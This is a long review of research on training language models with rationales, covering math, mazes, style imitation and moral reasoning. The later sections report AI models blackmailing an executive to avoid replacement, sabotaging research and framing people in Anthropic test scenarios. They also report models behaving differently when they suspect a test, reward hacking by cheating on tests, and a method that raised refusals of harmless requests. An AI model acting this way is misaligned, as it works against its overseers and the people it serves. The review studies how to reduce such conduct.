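Both studies suggest that rationales help most when a question takes several steps to answer and distract when a quick reading is enough. For quick judgments like Bridgewater's document sorting, a developer may do better without rationales. Maya's case involves both kinds of judgment. Many people would reach a verdict at once, but checking step 3 means searching for other ways to keep Tom off the road.

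### Scientific proposals with and without reasons

Those tasks all have answer keys. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) ran a small study closer to ethics or history, using questions that can have many good responses. They extracted 32,557 records from scientific papers, each with a technical problem, the solution the researchers chose, and their stated reason for choosing it. They trained two versions of each of two 32-billion-parameter models. One version learned to go straight from the problem to the solution, and the other learned to give the reason first. They then trained both versions with a round of reinforcement learning, in which another language model did most of the scoring.

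The test used 156 problems from papers published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 graded the proposed solutions from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. The scores for Qwen3-32B were:

| Quality | Before training | Trained without reasons | Trained with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.80 |
| Feasibility | 7.21 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| Technical detail | 4.53 | 3.22 | 4.05 |

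Cohen and Hope conclude that rationales are a useful training signal for Qwen, and that learning why a method fits makes solutions more original and substantial. But the untrained model had the highest score in every row, so training seems to have made Qwen worse, and the rationales seem to have made the decline smaller. For the other model, a version of Qwen already trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, rationales made no significant difference.

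The length and detail of the solutions could explain a good part of the Qwen result. Solutions in the extracted records average only 38 words, so training may have taught the models to be brief, which would lower their scores for technical detail. The version trained with reasons wrote longer solutions than the one trained without, and its advantage tended to be larger when it elaborated more. Cohen and Hope think the extra detail was worthwhile, because the version with reasons elaborated less on the problems where it lost. However, a judge model biased toward detail could produce the same pattern.

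The rationales were also imperfect, and better ones might have helped more. Another language model checked a sample of records against the papers and found that only 74% of the rationales were the researchers' own justification.

### Damaging the reasoning on purpose

If a model learns to reason by copying good reasoning, copying bad reasoning should work less well. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on math problems in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They started with 4,618 correct solutions written by QwQ, a reasoning model. Each contained long reasoning, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy final solution. The researchers damaged the solutions in different ways, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, and averaged each copy's scores on four math benchmarks.

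| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Thinking steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Thinking steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Thinking steps taken from other problems | 44.5 |

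Training on solutions that all ended in wrong answers reduced the gain by only about 3 points. Shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain, even though every step was still present and about the right problem. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters much more than the content of individual steps.

The models trained on shuffled steps learned only the form of reasoning. More than 92% of their responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. They also referred back to calculations they had never done. Similarly, a model trained on reasoning with two thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but scored about 3 points lower.

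The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates the findings. Replacing all the digits destroyed the model's ability, so some of the content matters. A solution with a wrong final answer may also consist mostly of sound steps. Some of the differences are also small enough to be noise. Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, and removing 20% of the "wait" sentences apparently did more harm than removing 50%.

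The tolerance of bad digits may have another explanation. Qwen already knew arithmetic, scoring 56.7 before fine-tuning, so it may have had little to learn from the digits and more to learn from the habit of checking and starting again. Li and colleagues found some support for this by letting the original model try each problem many times and using a perfect checker to pick out a correct attempt. With between 2 and 16 attempts, it did about as well as the fine-tuned model did with one. Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to draw out an existing ability, making the model more likely to solve on its first attempt problems that used to take several.

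### Mazes solved with the wrong reasoning

To rule out existing ability, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The rationale for each maze was a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing every square it considered and closed before it found the path. A program could check every step of the record.

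One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each paired with only its correct path. A second model also received the correct record of the A\* search for each maze. A third received the record for a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. This is like training a model on a question about the First World War, followed by an essay on the fall of Rome and then the correct answer to the question.

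The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, using 50,000 mazes and search records in plain English. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved. All training mazes were of one type, so the last two columns test models on unfamiliar types.

| Model and training | Same type | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
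| From scratch, correct records | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped records | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, path only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct records | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped records | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

In the models trained from scratch, irrelevant reasoning helped as much as correct reasoning. The model trained on swapped records wrote a search through a different maze and then gave the right path for the one it had to solve. When the training mazes were of a different type, the model trained on swapped records solved 89.1% of mazes like those in training, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct records. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the intermediate text might work like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

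The Qwen3-8B results look rather different, though the researchers regard them as largely consistent with this. Qwen needed almost no records for the familiar type of maze. As the researchers acknowledge, it may already have been able to solve mazes and only needed to learn the answer format. On mazes with long corridors, correct records raised its success rate by 21 points, while swapped records slightly lowered it. On open caves, training on paths alone worked best. So in a model that has already learned a lot, correct reasoning sometimes taught something that swapped reasoning did not.

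*Beyond Semantics* also tests the limits of copied reasoning. When the model trained from scratch on correct records solved a familiar type of maze, its search record was valid 98% of the time. In a separate test with a smaller training set, the researchers used mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. The model solved only 16% of the hardest group, and about half of the records for those solved mazes contained an error. Reinforcement learning on the final path didn't reliably improve the reasoning. In one model, it raised the success rate from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with valid records fell from 81% to 43%.

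A companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), found that correct reasoning and correct answers also do not always occur together when pretrained models answer questions about text. A small Llama model trained on correct reasoning often wrote correct reasoning but gave a wrong answer. This happened in up to 95% of cases on one dataset, but only about 5% on another.

### How much of this applies to moral and historical arguments

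The maze experiments scored models on their answers, so they don't show that the quality of expert rationales is unimportant in ethics or history, where the rationale is a large part of what people want. A historian would have no use for a sensible verdict on the First World War if the reasoning given for it was about Rome. If Valmeekam and colleagues had graded the reasoning instead of the paths, the model trained on correct records would have scored much higher than the model trained on swapped records, which never produced a valid record. Copying correct reasoning did teach the model to write correct reasoning, at least for familiar mazes.

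The altered step 3 in Maya's case is a small, local flaw, more like a wrong digit than a shuffled solution. Going by the results of Li and colleagues, training on a few thousand rationales with flaws like this might do little harm to a model's verdicts, though its arguments could still get much worse. In mathematics, a model that can already do arithmetic can ignore a bad digit, and if it doesn't, a wrong answer will eventually reveal the error. Nobody knows whether models are equally resistant to an argument that skips the gentler alternatives, and no answer key would reveal that mistake.

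Answer keys also helped to select the training data. Zhu and colleagues discarded every rationale that led to a wrong answer, and most of the solutions in Li and colleagues' experiments had passed a similar check. The nearest equivalent in ethics would be to keep only the rationales that reach the majority verdict, but this would also discard the sound steps in dissenting rationales.

The model's existing ability is an even bigger complication. Models have seen a great deal of moral philosophy and history in training, so one that improves after training on expert rationales may already have had the ability, just as Qwen could already solve many of the math problems if given several attempts. A developer can check this before training by having the original model write about 16 rationales for each case. No perfect checker exists to pick out the good ones, but ethicists can look for any that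 state what step 3 depends on. If several do, fine-tuning may only need to make them more common. If none do, and the trained model then finds the gap in new cases, that is better evidence that it learned something. The evidence would be stronger still if a copy trained on damaged rationales did not improve in the same way.

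## Copying the style of experts

After training a model on ethicists' rationales, a developer might mix its essays with essays by ethicists and ask other ethicists to pick out the human ones. This test needs no answer key. However, the more often a model that had learned only the ethicists' style would pass, the less evidence passing provides about a model's reasoning.

Suppose 90% of models that reason well would pass the test, and the developer initially thinks a model is equally likely to reason well or to have learned only the form of good reasoning. If 10% of form-only models would also pass, a pass should raise the developer's confidence that the model reasons well from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If 80% of them would pass, it should raise that confidence only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. These figures are invented, but several experiments give some idea of how easily form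 alone can persuade readers.

### Raters who liked the wrong answers

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small, open models could nearly match ChatGPT if they were fine-tuned on its answers, as many people in the technology industry thought in early 2023. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were trained mostly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

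The researchers also gave the models tests with known answers, covering factual knowledge, coding and exam questions. The copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, the largest model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The copies had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one type of learning algorithm improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

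Copying worked better when the training matched the test. After training on about 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, the largest model scored 27% on that test. Some of the improvement may come from the format of the answers, because the test counts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference. Learning to answer in a few words will raise a model's score, since a chatty answer may be marked wrong even when it contains the right fact.

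The crowd workers had little time and no special knowledge, and Gudibande and colleagues recommend using experts instead. The researchers found the same trends with GPT-4 as the judge. Using a judge model's preferences as a reward is therefore risky, since the trained model can learn the style the judge rates highly.

### Picking out Daniel Dennett

Experts distinguished the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from a language model's imitations more often than chance, but less often than the researchers had expected. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each one four times. The researchers used the model's answers without selecting the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the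 time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out from the model's 51% of the time, while the researchers had predicted 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and the 98 ordinary research participants were near chance. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

If we assume that an expert either recognized Dennett's answer or guessed at random, we can estimate the rate of recognition $r$:

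$$r + \frac{1-r}{5} = 0.51, \quad \text{so } r \approx 0.39.$$

On this assumption, the experts recognized Dennett about four times in ten. GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model's answers would probably be harder to distinguish from Dennett's.

But the experts were looking for the answer that Dennett wrote, which need not be the one with the best argument. A model's answer could sound like Dennett because the model had worked out what follows from his views, or because it had repeated a position from one of his books. It could also sound like him and contain a bad inference. The experts' correct choices are just as hard to interpret, since an expert can reject a sound argument because of an uncharacteristic phrase. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model is a better philosopher than one that failed.

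### Novelists' styles

More recent models can satisfy expert readers even when those readers compare quality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave AI models the same task, at first using only a prompt with 20 sample passages. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

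The expert writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The experts never judged their own work. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher values favor the AI passage.

| Readers and question | AI with a prompt only | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
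| Experts: better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers: better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios can make a preference look more lopsided than it is. The odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a 74% chance that an expert picks the AI passage for style, and the 1.87 to a 58% chance that an expert picks it for quality. Still, fine-tuning turned a strong expert preference for human writing into a preference for AI writing. It also made the AI writing harder for software to detect. Pangram, a program that looks for AI-written text, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

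Within the range the researchers tried, models fine-tuned on more of an author's text didn't please readers more, and the median cost per author was only $81. However, readers saw just one passage from each fine-tuned model, so the comparison is based on 30 AI passages.

The way Chakrabarty and colleagues trained and tested these models limits what we can conclude about reasoning from the result. They cut each book into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's prose. In the test, both humans and models received a detailed description of what to write about. They still needed skill to choose words, sentences and a narrative voice, but the description supplied most of the content.

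The equivalent for Maya's case would be to have a model write up the four steps of the rationale in the style of a particular ethicist. Readers might find the essay elegant and entirely in character whether the model received the original step 3 or the flawed one. This is one reason to remove differences in style before graders read the arguments.

### Writing like 1871

Historical questions can be used to score style and substance separately. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question gives a context, such as a New York religious magazine in 1903 or a US Army engineer writing about coastal guns in 1861, and the model has to answer as a writer in that context might have.

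Two programs score the style of the answers, one by estimating when a passage was written and the other by estimating whether a human wrote it. A judge model scores substance by comparing each answer with authentic passages and, on harder questions, also with wrong answers. Some questions test knowledge and simple inference, and others require a new piece of writing. In cloze questions, the model fills a gap in a text, usually by following the text's logic. One of these, from a 1910 book about Argentina, requires the model to finish a sentence about French trade with a clause that revises what the first half leads the reader to expect.

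The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from 160 other books of the period to see whether training on period texts would help. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4.1 and with GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model that they did not fine-tune. Higher scores are better.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds human | 11.9 | 88.4 | 23.7 |
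| Sounds like the right date | 65.8 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Cloze | 65.6 | 38.9 | 93.0 |
| Knowledge and inference | 68.9 | 62.7 | 96.1 |
| New writing | 44.0 | 53.8 | 71.4 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved GPT-4.1's style but made it much worse at cloze questions, even though the training examples included cloze questions. The drop in knowledge and inference is small enough to be due to chance. The score for new writing rose by 9.8 points, just short of the 11 that Underwood and colleagues treat as significant. Even a real gain would be hard to interpret, because the judge model's score depends partly on whether an answer fits its social context, which includes style.

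GPT-6 Astra is far better than the fine-tuned model at filling logical gaps, but far easier to recognize as a machine. Ranking the two models by how human they sound would therefore put the weaker reasoner first. Underwood and colleagues advise giving the human-sounding score little weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily. A program also assigns that score, and a historian might be harder to fool.

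A second experiment in *Chronologic* shows how a gain in style can look like a gain in judgment. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 14.6 million tokens, mostly prose from 1875 to 1924. This time they scored models by which of the given answers they assigned the highest probability. Accuracy on cloze questions rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, but this may not reflect a better ability to follow an argument. The original model may have scored so badly because it assigned modern wording a higher probability than authentic wording. After learning the period's style, it could choose the authentic answer more often without following the logic any better. Its accuracy on knowledge and inference fell from 37.0% to 34.4%.

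Style isn't always superficial, though. Underwood and colleagues compare an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model's phrase "the primary driver". Unlike the modern wording, the older one implies a single cause. Similarly, a historian who writes that the alliance system "caused" the First World War is making a different claim from one who writes that it "contributed". A model that learns when historians choose each word may be learning something about causal judgment, or it may just be learning which word is more common.

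The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 shows that a model can get much better at style while getting worse at reasoning. It is a single model trained on a small set of examples, so it doesn't show that training on style usually harms reasoning. Together with the earlier copies of ChatGPT, though, it makes it hard to assume that form-only models would rarely pass. If an ethicist can't tell a model's essay from a colleague's, the prose is convincing, but the ethicist would still have to check whether the reasoning is as good.

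### Philosophers who preferred the machine

Experts who discover that they like a machine's work can change their opinion of the machine or of what makes work good. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed expert writers after a similar contest and report that preferring AI writing shook the writers' confidence in their own taste and made them question what good writing is.

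Philosophers seem to have reacted differently. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 people in academic philosophy, from undergraduates to professors, for three years, though a few dropped out. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI answers. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one question, and an OpenAI model answered them all. The participants then rated the anonymous answers from 1 to 5, using criteria they had written.

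| Year | Model | Average AI score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025, the AI answers scored higher on all six criteria, including rigor (4.4 against 3.9) and originality (3.8 against 3.6), but in interviews the same people increasingly denied that AI could do real philosophy. In 2023, one professor dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". A year later, most participants were using AI as an assistant, for tasks such as sorting definitions. By 2025 they readily credited it with formal skill, and one said it was better than some students at spotting fallacies. But they had come to think that philosophy requires things like lived experience, personal commitment and a willingness to question the terms of a problem.

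In a later revision of the study, Meng and some of the same colleagues write that the participants' beliefs about AI did not keep up with their own ratings of it, and they call this gap "a failure of expectation calibration". In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Weinberg (2026) writes that the philosophers may have been moving the goalposts, or the experience may have helped them say more clearly what philosophy is, and he suspects a little of both.

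The originality scores are the best evidence that participants were moving the goalposts. They insisted in interviews that originality was beyond AI, then rated its answers as more original than the human ones when they didn't know who wrote them. But the difference was only 0.2 points, and Meng and colleagues report no test of whether it could be due to chance. The human answers may also have been a weak standard, since nothing in the study ensured that professors put as much work into them as they would into a paper.

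People who have used a model for three years may have become more discerning, because they may notice faults that a single answer doesn't reveal. One participant challenged a model's argument for free will by trying to show that it led to an absurd conclusion. The model went back to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Someone rating only the original argument could have given it full marks for rigor and later decided, without inconsistency, that the model couldn't defend it.

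The study can't settle which reading is right, because the participants never applied their stricter standards blind. They could have put the same objection to the human and AI authors, then rated the replies without knowing who wrote them. Lower scores for the AI replies would have supported the claim of better discernment. If the AI replies had scored as well and the philosophers had then asked for something else, the better explanation would have been that they were moving the goalposts. A blind rating of the text couldn't test the requirement of lived experience, because that requirement concerns the author's life.

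## Training on reasons for moral choices

A model that had learned only the style of ethical writing would write better essays but otherwise behave as before. If training on reasons also changes how a model acts in situations unlike the training examples, the effect is harder to dismiss as imitation. The strongest evidence of such a change comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on explanations of why some actions are better than others, and it became much less likely to blackmail people in simulated emergencies.

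### A dilemma with one way out

Anthropic built the blackmail scenario for a 2025 study of 16 models. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. Alex reads that the company has changed direction and will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that has different goals. Alex also reads that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

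The designers deliberately ruled out gentler options. The emails imply that employees have already tried to change Kyle's mind, that nobody can reach the CEO, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. Alex therefore has no harmless way to protect its goal, so the equivalent of step 3 in Maya's rationale is roughly true here. A model that blackmails Kyle goes wrong at the next step, when it concludes that the goal justifies the harm. Nearly everyone would agree that it shouldn't blackmail him, so the test has a known right answer.

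Kutasov and colleagues combined this scenario with two others, one in which an AI can sabotage research and one in which it can frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across the three scenarios.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests. Claude invented the scenarios and responded to them, and a judge model removed every response in which Claude gave in to temptation. Training on the remaining examples, about 10,000 in all, only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly found that removing harmful actions from an open model's training transcripts did not meaningfully reduce misconduct.

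Kutasov and colleagues then changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding instructions to its prompt, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only the responses. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger training set.

Two of the published examples show the difference. In one, written without the added instructions, an AI that inspects boats refuses to sabotage a rival system but spends most of its response on its goals of keeping vessels safe and limiting downtime. In the other, written with those instructions, an AI could falsify performance data to survive an unfair comparison. It explains that falsifying the data would be deception, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels.

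The second AI gives better reasons, but it also does something better than just refusing, so the drop from 15% to 3% may reflect better examples of conduct as well as better reasoning.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The most efficient training set was very different from the tests. In it, Claude advised users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The scenarios involved no threat to an AI and no emails for Claude to send.

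In one example, someone who protects a regional power grid from hackers asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to affect without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response, but an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a number and says the decision should involve other people who understand the grid. It also asks whether a faster approval process would solve the problem without giving the software more authority. The altered step 3 in Maya's case lacks this search for a gentler alternative.

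Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios:

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
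| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated test of misbehavior. That result matters more than its score on the three scenarios, because training on test-like scenarios can teach a model to pass only that kind of test. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

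The advice went through several drafts. In the last step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the response to fit that part better. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as the model without this training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas therefore did little good without the final rewrite.

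### Claude's own reasons

"Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation that Claude shows the user. The training data had extended thinking turned off, so it contained no separate chain of thought before the response. The results show that training on explanations improved conduct, but not that the trained model's explanations are faithful.

Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the advice, including the rationales, that the researchers then used to train it, so this isn't a test of learning from human experts. The model could evidently already write such rationales when given the right instructions and the relevant principles. Training may have drawn out this existing ability by teaching it to write them without that help.

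Putting those instructions and principles into the untrained model's prompt during the blackmail test would directly check whether training drew out what was already in the model. If a full set of principles brought the blackmail rate close to 1%, that would support this view. Simple prohibitions aren't enough to bring it that low. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, along with two similar rules, the rate fell from 96% to 37%.

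### Learning about the constitution from documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they also tried teaching the principles directly. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, as well as fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories narrate a character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. Many are about difficult everyday conversations, and the stories don't target the situations in the tests.

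Training on a large collection of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than 22% because this experiment measured only blackmail and started with models from an earlier stage. In related experiments, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

To check whether models had memorized the constitution without acting on it, the researchers compared models trained on different collections of documents. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. This is only moderate evidence against mere memorization, because larger collections could have improved recall and behavior separately. The fall in blackmail is stronger evidence, because the constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios, so a model couldn't pass just by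 reciting it.

However, the trained models answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently. Even Opus 4.5 did this, and further training on good answers didn't eliminate the difference. The researchers take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with Claude. A model might learn the constitution partly as a set of facts about a character, much as a historian can describe a Stoic's views without being a Stoic.

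A model's stated beliefs can also be a poor guide to how it will respond to later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an open model on 56,000 documents that presented cheating on programming tests as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped this would keep the model from misbehaving in other ways if it later learned to cheat. The model endorsed the documents' view, even in debate, but when the researchers rewarded it for cheating, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Documents steered later behavior as intended when they taught a new association, such as a link between cheating and a particular ethical stance, but not when they had to override one the model already had.

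### Other explanations for the better conduct

Training may have given Claude a better picture of how an AI character behaves. Kutasov and colleagues think that an insufficiently trained model treats the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction would. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. If this explanation is right, the stories gave the model a more decent character to play, and the thoughtful adviser in the advice data may have done the same. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) applies a similar idea by rewarding beneficial traits directly, in the hope that they carry over to many kinds of situations.

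OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026, gives reason to doubt that a better picture of AI characters is enough. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and another on 230,000 about AIs behaving badly. The documents explained why the AI rejected the alternative. After further training in mathematics and coding, the two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. They scored about the same on most tests with realistic conversations. On tests where the model acted as an agent, neither differed significantly from a copy that had seen no such documents.

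OpenAI's result also counts against a simple claim that reasons carry over to new situations. But the copy trained on good behavior did better on a blackmail test, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's results don't conflict on that test. OpenAI left out safety training, while Anthropic found that its methods worked best in combination.

The last step rewrote the responses to fit the constitution, but it may also have made them clearer and more careful, which alone could explain why they helped. Comparing the rewritten responses with the originals can't separate these effects. A better comparison would have Claude rewrite the advice for general quality without seeing the constitution.

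*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) reports a similar comparison with small open models. Claude wrote about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories based on its constitution, and about as many based on a handbook of careful work that said nothing about values. Training on the constitution set made models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, while training on the handbook set made them worse, so general polish doesn't explain the improvement on those tests. The comparison can't show whether examples of good conduct or the reasons for it helped, because the constitution set contained both. The paper's final method, which subtracts the handbook's effects from the constitution's, also made models refuse more harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from caution.

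Claude may also have learned to defer to people. The most effective instructions for the test-like scenarios described an AI "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision", and in the power grid example Claude left the decision to others. After training on advice, one model in the blackmail scenario listed five options, including raising its concerns with management, and chose to accept the shutdown, largely because the company's leaders had approved it. This is better reasoning than going straight to blackmail, but a model that had only learned to defer would have made the same choice.

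In all three test scenarios, misconduct means working against people, so a model that always deferred to authority would get a perfect score. Such a model might also tell Maya she may go to Tom's employer, because the employer is responsible for the buses. It would probably say the same after Tom had handed over his keys.

Finally, training may have made Claude better at spotting tests. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it labeled the scenario real and 6.5% of those where it labeled it a test. The models Kutasov and colleagues used couldn't have read about the scenario, because they had finished their initial training before Anthropic published it, but a model can recognize a contrived story without having seen it before.

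### Reasoning from written safety rules

OpenAI trained models on reasons for their conduct before Anthropic did. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules. OpenAI gave a model requests along with the relevant human-written rules and recorded the model's chains of thought and answers, so people wrote none of the reasoning. It then removed the rules from the prompts, filtered the results with a reward model that was given the rules, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. Finally, it used the same reward model for reinforcement learning.

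This method trains the chain of thought itself, while Anthropic's advice data trained only the visible explanation. In one example, a user sent an encoded message asking for an untraceable way to pay for a pornography site. The model decoded the message in its chain of thought, recalled a rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. This is a good sign, because a model that had only become more cautious would have refused more harmless requests too. But o1 differed from the other models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning about rules. The approach has since spread. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes versions in which a stronger model writes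 the reasoning for a weaker one to learn, a form of rationale distillation.

A written rule gives the grader a standard for judging the reasoning. If OpenAI's policy forbids helping someone evade the police, a reward model can check whether the model found the policy and applied it in its chain of thought. Someone could write a rule for Maya too, such as "break a promise when lives are at stake and nothing else will work". A model could learn to apply it well, including in the case where Tom has handed over his keys. But ethicists disagree about whether the rule is right, and a model's skill at applying it doesn't show that it is.

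### Training the same model to hold opposing moral views

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to follow different moral theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by how much good they produce, deontology by duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics by the character they express. The researchers used 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, each with two possible actions. Claude reasoned from each theory's principles to choose an action, and its choices became the answer key. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude chose killing him under utilitarianism and refusing under deontology.

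After some fine-tuning on Claude's rationales, each copy went through reinforcement learning for one theory on 119 dilemmas. The reward had two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \min(0.3k,\ 2)$$

The verdict part was 3 for the action that the theory favored, −1 for the other action, and −3 for an unclear answer. The second part depended on $k$, the number of different words from a list associated with the theory that appeared in the model's reasoning. Seven such words earned the maximum of 2 points, whether or not the argument made sense. An and Du point out that keywords can't make up for a wrong verdict, since a wrong verdict with the maximum keyword score earns −1 + 2 = 1 point, while a right verdict without any keywords earns 3. But if two rationales reach the same verdict, the one with more of the listed words scores higher. In Maya's case, the reward would not distinguish the original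 step 3 from the altered one unless they happened to contain different numbers of keywords.

The researchers tested each copy on 50 new dilemmas:

| Training | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Toward utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Toward deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

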